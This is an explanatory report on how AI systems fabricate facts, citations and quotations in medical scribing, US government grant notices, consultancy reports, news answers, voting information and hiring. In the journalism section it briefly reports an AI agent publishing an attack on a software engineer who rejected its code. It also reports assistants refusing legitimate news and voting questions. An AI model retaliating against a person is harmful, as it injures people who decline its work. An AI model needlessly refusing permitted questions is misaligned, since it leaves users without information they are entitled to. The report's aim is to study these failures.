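Evidence that AI scribes save time is weaker. The meta-analysis estimates a standardised reduction of 0.24 in documentation time, but the confidence interval runs from a large saving to a moderate increase. Careful checking also takes time, so a clinic that plans to fill all the saved minutes with extra appointments leaves less time for the review that is supposed to make the notes safe.

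The trial by Lukac and colleagues provides little evidence about how accurate the notes were. It covered 48,349 visits in the two scribe groups, but the researchers surveyed physicians about errors and did not audit the notes, so the results exclude any errors that the physicians did not notice.

### Whether a scribe is a medical device

In many countries, a product that counts as a medical device must meet safety rules before doctors can use it. In Great Britain, whether an AI scribe counts as one depends on its intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) states in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) that a product is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. The same applies to software that drafts a discharge letter from existing records, or suggests clinical codes for conditions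 that someone named in the conversation.

A scribe counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or to order tests without a clinician's approval. Advertising can also make it one. The MHRA gives the example of two products that work identically, but only one is a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

The MHRA holds that unintended outputs do not inherently give a product a new intended purpose, so a tendency to fabricate does not in itself change a product's regulatory status. This applies even when an AI scribe invents a diagnosis, though the reader then receives a diagnosis that no clinician made, much as if the software had suggested one. The MHRA still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before they resort to warnings.

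This position is less demanding than the terms the NHS had recently set for suppliers. An October 2025 notice in the NHS's *Latest news* required scribe suppliers to hold Class 1 medical device accreditation, a low-risk category, to join a planned national registry. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates have objected to the new guidance, arguing that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

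NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to NHS organisations on the day the guidance appeared, states that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. The NHS therefore does not formally allow reliance on scribes, but a clinician who skims a note and signs it relies on the scribe anyway. NHS England asks organisations to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without an adequate check. Later experiments on clinicians who receive wrong advice are directly relevant to how serious that risk is.

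British policy may change again. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare.

The position in the United States is less settled. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the agency's January 2026 guidance leaves its view of the full range of documentation tools unclear. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the paper contains 26 questions for public comment and is neither draft nor final guidance.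 GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's auditor, warns that the accuracy of note-taking tools may be difficult to verify.

Australia's experience shows how a rule based on intended purpose can fail. The country's regulator examined 12 AI scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device, such as generating a diagnosis that the clinician had not stated. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that none of the suppliers had registered their products as devices. They had relied on standard disclaimers instead.

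## What happens when fabrications enter government decisions?

While a false entry in a medical record usually affects one patient, a false source in a government policy document can affect everyone the policy covers, few of whom will ever read the document. The fullest account of such a case comes from an American lawsuit over teenage pregnancy prevention grants.

### The grant rules and their seven citations

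Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2009 and gave it $101 million for 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awards the money to health departments, universities and nonprofit groups. About three quarters is for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest is for developing and testing new ones. All the programmes must be medically accurate and age-appropriate.

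In 2025 HHS told grant holders to bring their programmes into line with President Trump's executive orders. Beryl Howell, a federal judge, threw out that notice in October. She found that its details came "solely" from ideological and political preferences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025). HHS did not appeal, but on 23 June 2026 it published new rules for the next round of grants. Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026), a brief from the lawsuit that followed, describes the main requirements. Applicants had to:

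- include "sexual risk avoidance" education, which teaches abstinence
- promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health
- follow the agency's priorities, which disfavour any content that normalises sexual activity among minors

Three days later HHS ended most of the existing grants, partway through a five-year cycle. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations lost their grants.

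HHS cited seven journal articles in the new notices. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, tried to find them all. Two did not appear to exist. Three others had real authors, but the journals HHS named had never published the articles. Their titles resembled those of articles the same authors had published elsewhere. The plaintiffs did not challenge the remaining two, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

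The plaintiffs argued that the real articles did not support HHS either. HHS had cited one article as evidence about "adolescent sexual decision-making", but its closest real counterpart measured sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners. HHS had cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviewed how well fertility-awareness methods of family planning work.

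A garbled citation of this kind is harder to catch than a wholly invented one, because a search for the author finds a real researcher and a search for the title finds something similar. The checker has to notice that the journal is wrong, then read the real article to learn that it is about a different subject.

Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and SIECUS, a group that promotes sex education, sued HHS in July 2026. They argued that the errors made it reasonable to infer that someone had used AI to draft the notices. HHS did not defend the false citations, according to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026). HHS argued mainly that the court could not hear the case, and added that a full review would show its actions were reasonable.

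### What the judge decided

On 19 August 2026 Christopher Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the new policy. He held that it was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard American courts use to strike down unreasonable or unexplained decisions by government agencies. Crosscheck quotes him as accepting that HHS was "perfectly entitled" to its own views on teenage pregnancy, but he held that it could not impose conditions that Congress had not intended or that were unreasonable or unexplained.

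On body literacy, Cooper remarked that HHS had cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The remark is not a finding that HHS used AI, and a careless person could also have made some of the errors. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from implementing the policy until he makes a final ruling, and does not mention AI.

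The citations were only one of the policy's weaknesses. *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, a statement by Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent some of the plaintiffs, quotes Cooper as saying that HHS had not rebutted evidence that abstinence-only programmes generally fail to delay sex or reduce pregnancy. HHS had also acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, so it was unlikely to have any proven programmes for grant holders to repeat. Seven accurate citations would have solved that problem only if they described programmes that had passed a rigorous evaluation.

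Cooper did not restore the grants that HHS had ended in June, Langreo (2026) reports in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*. According to Common Dreams, the grants totaled about $67 million, and Cooper thought it unclear whether he had the authority to reinstate them. HHS had argued that his court had no jurisdiction over claims about the ended agreements. The injunction is temporary and does not decide who will win the case (HealthDay, 2026).

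The ruling therefore brought little immediate relief. In late September, with less than a week of the fiscal year left, HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million, according to a letter from members of Congress that NPR obtained. Bridgercare, a Montana nonprofit that had provided sex education across 21 counties, expected to lay off staff. The plaintiffs had asked the court on 2 September to hold the funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. In October, lawyers for Hennepin County alleged that HHS had illegally awarded funds to a contractor linked to President Trump, with unusual haste and out of public view (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

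### Why public decisions are a special case

If a company adopts a policy because of a bad study, its customers can often go elsewhere, but a teenager in Montana cannot choose a different federal health department. Public bodies also spend public money and use powers that private organisations lack, so the law requires more of them.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American court reviews how an agency reached a policy, not whether the policy is wise. According to earlier cases cited in the plaintiffs' memorandum, an agency must consider the factors that Congress intended and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency that abandons a long-standing policy must also give good reasons and take account of people who relied on the old one.

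An invented study cannot supply the rational connection because it contains no facts, and a real study of a different subject cannot supply it either. The court can therefore reject the evidence without finding out whether a language model or a hurried official produced it.

If the only source supporting a rule is invented, the government has given the people subject to that rule no valid reason for it, even if the AI system rarely fabricates.

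The legal protection is uneven, however. HHS argued that Congress had left these spending decisions to its discretion, so courts could not review them. It relied on a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court refused to review the Indian Health Service's decision to close a programme. Congress had never mentioned that programme in the relevant spending laws, and the Service had paid for it from a lump sum. The plaintiffs replied that Congress had set clear conditions for the teen pregnancy money, including proof of effectiveness. Where Congress sets no conditions, a court may have no standard to apply, and a false citation may have no legal consequence.

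Courts also act late. Cooper ruled eight weeks after HHS published the notices, which is fast for a lawsuit, but by then the application deadline had passed and most existing programmes had lost their funding. The pupils in those programmes were not parties to the case, so they depended on organisations with lawyers to bring it.

### Fabricated support for a policy already chosen

A false citation does not necessarily change a decision. The useful question is whether officials would have decided differently without it.

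HHS had probably settled much of its teen pregnancy policy before anyone wrote the citations. It imposed several of the same restrictions in 2025, when, in Howell's words, it "did not provide any reasoning or evidence". Crosscheck argues that the fabrications then appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. The sequence fits that account but does not show that anyone intended to deceive. Whatever the user's motive, a language model is especially likely to invent evidence when asked to find support for a claim with little research behind it.

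Body literacy is a less certain case. The plaintiffs present it as one of the conditions that HHS added in 2026, so an official could have adopted the idea because of a false claim about its benefits. The court papers and the quoted parts of the ruling don't show whether the false claim or the decision to adopt the idea came first.

Other governments have had similar trouble. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which AI hallucinations had embarrassed governments.

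The best-known American example before the grant notices was the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report of May 2025, a broad assessment of children's health led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. According to HealthDay, the Washington Post found that several studies cited in the first version did not exist and that at least 21 of its 522 footnotes linked to dead pages. The dead links make up 4% of the footnotes, but this is not a fabrication rate, because a link can also break when a real page moves.

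It is hard to trace a particular decision to one of the missing studies, because the report was an assessment rather than a rule and Kennedy had promoted many of its themes for years. Officials can also misuse evidence without AI. Techdirt describes a June 2025 HHS report to Congress on COVID vaccines that cited unpublished studies and misrepresented others. Checking that each source exists would not have exposed the misrepresentations.

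Governments also buy advice that contains fabrications. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health workforce plan, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly $1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, later found that the plan cited papers that did not exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes one citation that listed the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy as an author. She had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

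Deloitte replied that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the plan. It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations.

Deloitte's 237-page study of welfare compliance for the Australian government, published in July 2025, had similar faults. A researcher found references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte had to refund part of its fee and published a revised version disclosing that it had used an OpenAI model. Here too, it maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings.

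That defence may be correct. A recommendation supported by ten sound studies can still hold if an eleventh turns out to be fabricated. But according to the Independent, Deloitte used made-up papers in Canada to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. The firm would need to show what other evidence supports each of those conclusions. Any conclusion without such evidence is an unsupported opinion that the province paid for as research.

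The West Midlands Police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters is the closest known example of a fabrication affecting a decision. The fabricated football match in the report could not have caused the original advice to ban the supporters, because that advice came before the written report. But the advisory group had the report when it reconsidered the ban, so the fabrication may have helped keep the ban in place. Its effect is difficult to isolate because the police had also given other reasons.

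Outsiders found the false citations in the grant notices, the MAHA report and both Deloitte documents. As with court filings, these cases partly reflect which errors are easy to find. Anyone with a published report and a library catalogue can check whether a cited article exists, but few people outside a department see its internal briefings or case files.

### Decisions about one person

A fabrication is more likely to change the outcome when a decision depends on a few facts about one person. In asylum cases, for example, officials often consider whether an applicant's account is consistent. If an AI summary of the interview gives the wrong date for an arrest, an official may think the applicant has contradicted an earlier statement and disbelieve the rest of the account. The applicant may receive a refusal without seeing the summary.

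The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews. In 2025 it reported that the tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. It also reported removing 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. The 9% includes summaries with missing references and excludes any errors that nobody noticed, so it is not a fabrication rate.

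At those rates, the tool would save about 38 hours over 100 cases and produce about nine faulty summaries. An official who compared each summary with the full transcript would catch more of the faults, but the comparison could easily take longer than the 23 minutes saved per case, and then the tool would save no time.

Officials still have a good case for using such tools, because delay also harms people. People waiting months for an asylum decision cannot plan their lives, and people waiting for a benefit may have no income. Officials also make mistakes when they write summaries themselves, especially when they have too many cases. A fair trial of the tools would count the errors in AI and human summaries and record how many led to a wrong decision.

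Trials of general office software do not show how often an AI summary would mislead an official deciding a benefit claim. In a British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Much of the work was routine drafting and summarising. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no firm evidence that time savings had raised productivity.

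Departments can reduce the risk by starting with tasks whose results are quick to check. An official could probably have looked up HHS's seven citations in an afternoon, which is little work for a programme worth $101 million. A tool that finds the relevant paragraph of asylum guidance is also fairly safe if it shows the official the original text. A summary of a long interview takes much longer to check, and an error in it can do more harm.

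People who receive a wrong decision may have a legal remedy. In an asylum case in 2004, the Court of Appeal in England held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if it causes unfairness. The true fact must be verifiable, the applicant must not be responsible for the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the decision, though not necessarily a decisive one. An arrest date invented by an AI tool could meet all these conditions. To prove the mistake, the applicant would need the tool's summary and the interview transcript, but not an explanation of how the model works.

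## What happens when AI is used to report or answer questions about the news?

Newsrooms use language models to research, write and summarise stories, and people also ask AI assistants about the news directly. A newsroom can check a draft before publishing it, but no editor sees an assistant's answer, so only the reader can check it. About 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Among people under 35, 16% did.

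### How well assistants answer questions about the news

The fullest study of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In mid-2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists then judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

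They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common were:

- sourcing problems (31%), such as a cited page that did not support the answer, or no source at all
- accuracy problems (20%), including outdated facts and altered quotations
- missing context (14%), which could mislead a reader new to the subject

One answer could have several of these problems, and only some of them are fabrications. The headline of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45%. That is too strong, because the 45% could include correct answers that had no source.

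Even the accuracy figure includes errors other than fabrication. In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope. Copilot did the same in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Both answers were outdated, since Francis had been pope until April. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as fact. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists hallucinated sources alongside other faults, such as an over-confident tone and a refusal to answer a legitimate question.

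Gemini also raises the overall figure. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants (about 34% on average). The difference came mostly from sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72% of answers and no other assistant exceeded 24%. The four assistants differed little on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

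### Quotations that nobody spoke

The study's closest measure of fabrication is the accuracy of direct quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% (about 126 answers, or 5% of the total) had a significant problem with the accuracy of those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted people least often.

Some of these quotations were apparently invented outright. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer included a statement from a city council spokesperson that the BBC could not find in the cited article or anywhere else.

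The same answer altered a real quotation. The leader of the Unite union had spoken of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation". This roughly kept her meaning, but another Perplexity answer changed the meaning of a statement. The European Parliament had declared that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", and Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet".

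Assistants also credited real words to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister.

Grounding did not prevent these errors. A model with an article in its prompt can still generate a paraphrase, because many wordings are plausible, and put quotation marks around it. A reader can catch this by searching the cited page for the exact words. Checking everything in an answer takes far longer, up to several hours according to some of the journalists. Few readers would do that, especially if they already trust the answer. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

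The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and the report calls on regulators to act. Their journalists also judged how assistants had treated their own organisations' work. But the researchers did not choose questions to trip the assistants up, and the broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that keep some assistants off their websites. The researchers also had to fix the questions well in advance, so the test probably included fewer breaking stories, which assistants are known to handle badly.

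### What has changed since the study

The figures are for products that developers have since replaced. The broadcasters tested free versions between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The EBU hoped to keep repeating the research, but it was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

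The BBC had run a smaller test about six months before the international one. The share of answers in the BBC's samples with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in the first test to 37% of 237 in the second. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. The first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the improvement in comparable products may have been larger.

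The assistants also became less likely to refuse to answer, turning down 17 of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first test. The EBU and BBC cite similar results from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In its tests, chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025. NewsGuard linked this to a rise in false answers, and fewer refusals help readers only if the extra answers are mostly right.

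Tests from 2026 still show serious problems, but their methods differ too much to establish a trend. Forum AI, a company run by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The failure rate was 90% when Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

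The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. A citation is therefore a poor sign of accuracy unless the reader opens it. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an early 2026 study for the New York Times in which Google's AI Overviews often cited pages that did not support their claims. The error rate ranged from 37% to 56%, depending on the model.

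Assistants did better when journalists tested them on foreign propaganda. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives roughly three quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. The comparison is reasonable because most people who stopped using assistants would go back to search engines, and they would make mistakes there too.

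### Questions about how to vote

A wrong answer about voting can cause someone to lose their vote. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains that questions about voting are hard to answer because American election rules differ between states, and often between counties, and may change from one election to the next.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers gave seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, popular Google searches about candidates and voting. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or misstated a fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of all the answers in the sample could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on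 the wrong day or skip a required step.

The results depended more on the service than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were false or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from all seven services, the other four averaged about 7%. These rates may not hold for versions or settings that the researchers didn't test.

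Spanish speakers were less likely to get an answer. In Spanish, 32% of responses to voting questions were refusals, errors or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't mislead voters, but they may still miss a deadline. An assistant that can't answer reliably could link to the local election office's website, where voters can quickly check the date.

Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports error rates as high as 48% from a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. This figure does not conflict with the overall rate of 13.9%, because it is the top of a range.

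### How invented material reached print

When a newsroom uses AI, at least one person whose job includes checking has to miss a fabrication before it is published. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how this can happen.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited fake titles to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI without checking the titles. King Features, which sells material to many newspapers, supplied the list in a supplement that nobody in the Sun-Times newsroom reviewed. Readers noticed the fake titles within days. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition, and King Features stopped working with the writer.

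The same month, Wired, a technology magazine, published a feature about couples who had married inside the video game Minecraft, under the byline Margaux Blanchard, apparently a false identity. An editor handled the story, but Wired later admitted that it skipped the usual fact-check and a senior editor's review. The editors became suspicious when the writer refused the normal methods of payment. Two AI-detection programs rated the text as probably human, but Wired investigated further and withdrew the article. Whoever used the name seems to have deceived the editors on purpose, so this case involves human fraud as well as AI.

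In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica attributed invented quotations to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software engineer. The article was about an AI agent that had published an attack on him after he rejected its code, a coincidence noted in the full headline of Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI*. One of the reporters explained that he had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog and had ended up with paraphrases. He had not checked them against the original. Shambaugh noticed, and Ars Technica retracted the article within days and apologised.

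The fourth case involves News-USA Today, a website that may have no working editorial checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that the site had quoted five EFF "experts" in two months, none of whom exist. EFF tried to contact the site and got no reply. On 9 June 2026, the site published another story, which quoted an invented EFF executive director. EFF suspects that the site used AI but has not established that it did. In an earlier case, the Arabian Post removed an article after EFF complained to an editor.

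In all four cases, the fabrications reached the public before anyone caught them. These cases are little help in estimating how many fabrications newsrooms stop, because editors rarely announce that they deleted an invented quotation from a draft.

### What newsroom checks can catch

The Sun-Times supplement failed because nobody checked whether the books and experts in it existed, which is easy to do. An editor could have looked up all 15 books in a library catalogue in less than half an hour, and a call to EFF would have established that it employed none of the experts.

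Quotations are harder to check because an editor normally trusts a reporter's notes and seldom phones the people quoted. That works reasonably well when the reporter heard the words, since inventing them would take deliberate dishonesty, but when software selects the quotations, an honest reporter can submit false ones without knowing. The remedy is to compare each quotation with the recording or the original text, which in the Ars Technica case was a public blog post.

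A summary can mislead even if every quotation in it is exact, because it may omit something important. An editor has to read the original to find out, which removes much of the time saved. (Reviewers also miss errors that they could have caught, for reasons that apply in every sector.)

After publication, the people mentioned in a story can also catch fabrications. Shambaugh knew he had not said the words Ars Technica attributed to him. But if a witness is invented, there is no such person to object, and if the story also names no employer, the fabrication may go unnoticed for years.

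Newsroom rules already cover most of this. In 2023 the Associated Press, an American news agency, told its staff to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material, which they must verify. Ars Technica's rules banned AI-generated text, except in clearly labelled demonstrations, when it published the false quotations. Such rules depend on reporters recognising that they are using AI output, and a reporter who thinks a tool is only copying text may not realise this.

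The benefits of AI in newsrooms are easier to illustrate than to measure. In 2024 New York Times reporters used AI to transcribe and search more than 400 hours of leaked recordings from an American group of election activists, then reviewed the relevant passages themselves. Few newsrooms would have had the time to listen to everything, and the reporters lost only the time it took to reject false leads. They used AI without relying on it, since they based the published story on the recordings. But one successful investigation does not show how much time such tools save on ordinary stories, or whether checking their output takes up the time saved.

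### How often human journalists are wrong

Newspapers made many errors before they had language models. *Accuracy Matters* (Maier, 2005) asked people named in stories from 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they found errors in 61% of them. Some of their complaints concerned judgement, such as exaggeration or a missing point of view. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) counted only factual errors and reported them in 48% of American stories, 52% of Italian ones and 60% of Swiss ones.

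The finding that 20% of assistants' answers had significant accuracy problems does not show that assistants are more accurate than newspapers, because the studies counted errors differently and nobody has yet applied one standard to both. Maier's sources knew the events first-hand and could report errors as small as a misspelt name or a wrong job title. The EBU and BBC's journalists counted a problem as significant only if it materially affected the answer. With lesser issues included, 81% of the answers had some problem, but that figure also covers sourcing and context.

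Getting a detail wrong about a real person is also different from inventing a person. If a reporter writes "Thomson" for "Thompson", readers can usually still find out who was meant, but they cannot trace an invented spokesperson to anyone real. Journalists sometimes invent people too, but they know they are doing it and may lose their careers if an editor finds out. Surveys like Maier's cannot measure how often journalists do this, because researchers cannot send questionnaires to invented people.

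The EBU and BBC argue that news organisations differ from AI assistants because they have robust processes for finding, acknowledging and correcting errors. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources had identified factual errors. Many of the sources had never told the newspaper about the errors.

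Errors in a news article are still easier to find and correct than errors in an AI assistant's answers. A published article is a single text that anyone can read, so a person it misquotes can find it, and a correction reaches everyone who opens it afterwards. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so a person it misquotes will probably never see the answer, and correcting it would not stop the assistant from misquoting them to someone else.

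## What happens when companies use AI to judge applicants or advise customers?

Job applicants rarely see what an employer's software has written about them, so they can be rejected because of a fabrication and never learn of it. Someone misquoted by a news site, by contrast, can usually read the article and complain. Companies also use language models to answer customers and write reports, where outsiders are more likely to spot false statements.

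According to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI tools to filter and rank candidates. That figure is not limited to language models. Software that only counts matching keywords may be unfair, but it can't fabricate anything about an applicant because it doesn't write about them.

### Where a fabrication could enter an application

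Language models can do at least four jobs in hiring. The examples below are hypothetical and concern a nurse who applies to a hospital.

| Use of the model | Possible fabrication | Could the nurse discover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising her CV | "Her registration lapsed in 2023" | Only if she sees the summary, which she could then disprove |
| Scoring her application | A low score with the reason "has never supervised staff", although her CV lists a team of 12 | Not from the score, but possibly from the reason |
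| Transcribing and assessing her interview | A quotation in which she admits to skipping a safety check | Only with the recording or an accurate transcript |
| Compiling background information | A dismissal that never happened | Possibly, if the employer has to show her the report |

An applicant's score is a judgement, not a fabrication, but it may depend on something the model fabricated. The model's stated reason may not help much in checking the score. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs and found that the models' decisions and stated reasons often did not match.

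Some employers have the material to check an AI assessment. The recruitment company micro1 sells a system that interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, rates each skill and gives an overall score out of 100. Its report links to the video and the full transcript, but recruiters typically don't open the link, according to *Better Together* (2025).

A fabrication can also favour an applicant. If a model invents a certificate for one candidate, the error harms the rival who misses out on an interview, and that rival has no right to see the other candidate's file.

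### What researchers have measured

Few researchers have counted fabrications in hiring, and the most detailed count concerns software that improves CVs rather than software that judges them. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, wrote ten synthetic CVs and paired each with two job advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each CV to suit each advertisement. A model from a different company checked the result against a list of all the original CV's claims to find new claims, inflated claims and missing qualifiers, such as "basic" before a skill.

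| Method | CVs with at least one unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per CV |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Strict instructions not to add or inflate anything | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary instructions, then correction by a person | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Ordinary instructions, newer model (Claude Fable 5) | 90.0% | 4.65 |

Takano left names off the CVs to protect privacy, and the model invented personal details to fill the gap in 6 of the 60 rewrites under ordinary instructions. Each advertisement also asked for something plausible that the CV lacked. In one batch under ordinary instructions, 47% of the rewrites implied that the candidate had it, compared with 5% under strict instructions. Claude Fable 5 implied this in 2 of 19 cases and invented no identities, so the newer model improved on the worst errors more than the 90% figure suggests.

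People who had changed careers seemed to fare worst. One CV combined German legal practice with localisation (adapting products for other countries), and the model rewrote some of the legal experience as leading localisation programmes. This pattern is tentative because Takano had only four such CVs.

Both applicants and recruiters use these tools, and recruiters may feed the improved CV into software that writes interview questions. An interviewer could then ask about a certificate the applicant never claimed to have, and mistake a puzzled answer for evasion. Takano describes this risk but has so far reported results only for the CV-rewriting stage.

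The 96.7% is not a rate for CV summaries. The test had models fit CVs to a job, which encourages them to fill gaps that a summary can leave. It also used synthetic CVs and an AI judge. Takano checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 18.

Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, found a similar problem with 25 synthetic CVs. Without safeguards, three models produced 2.48 to 5.36 detected hallucinations per CV, including technologies that did not exist at the time of the job. Five layers of safeguards cut this to 0.04 to 0.24. However, some detectors were not independent of the safeguards, so the low figures partly reflect the system being tested against its own checks.

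The largest study of CV summaries is *Bias in the Tails* by Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026). Four older, mostly small models produced almost a million summaries of synthetic CVs. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers used another model to estimate how well the CV supported each factual sentence. Support was high overall but weakened from the first sentence to the third. They did not turn these estimates into a rate of fabrication, and they caution that a change in the estimate does not necessarily mean a hallucination.

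The best figure for interviews comes from *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026). An AI evaluator assessed 216 synthetic interview answers on three criteria each and had to support its findings with quotations. Software then searched for the quotations in the answers. Of the 614 assessments that needed a quotation, 608 had one that appeared in the answer, and five (0.8%) had one that the software could not verify.

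An evaluator can quote a candidate accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. If a candidate says "I would normally warn the customer", the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the candidate did so on the occasion in question. In the same test, the evaluator recommended six answers that were rated too weak to recommend in an AI-assisted reference. Alsayed had deliberately left necessary information out of all six. This hints that reading too much into an incomplete answer is a bigger danger than inventing quotations, although six cases are few and no independent person verified the reference.

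Alsayed used written answers, so the results don't cover speech recognition. Little is known about how often that software invents words in job interviews. AI medical scribes have recorded false facts when answers were inaudible, but a clinic's error rate can't be used to estimate the rate for a video call in which people speak one at a time.

The evidence is limited because none of these measurements involved real applicants, and there is still no good published estimate of how often employers' systems fabricate information. An employer that wants a dependable limit on error would have to measure its own system.

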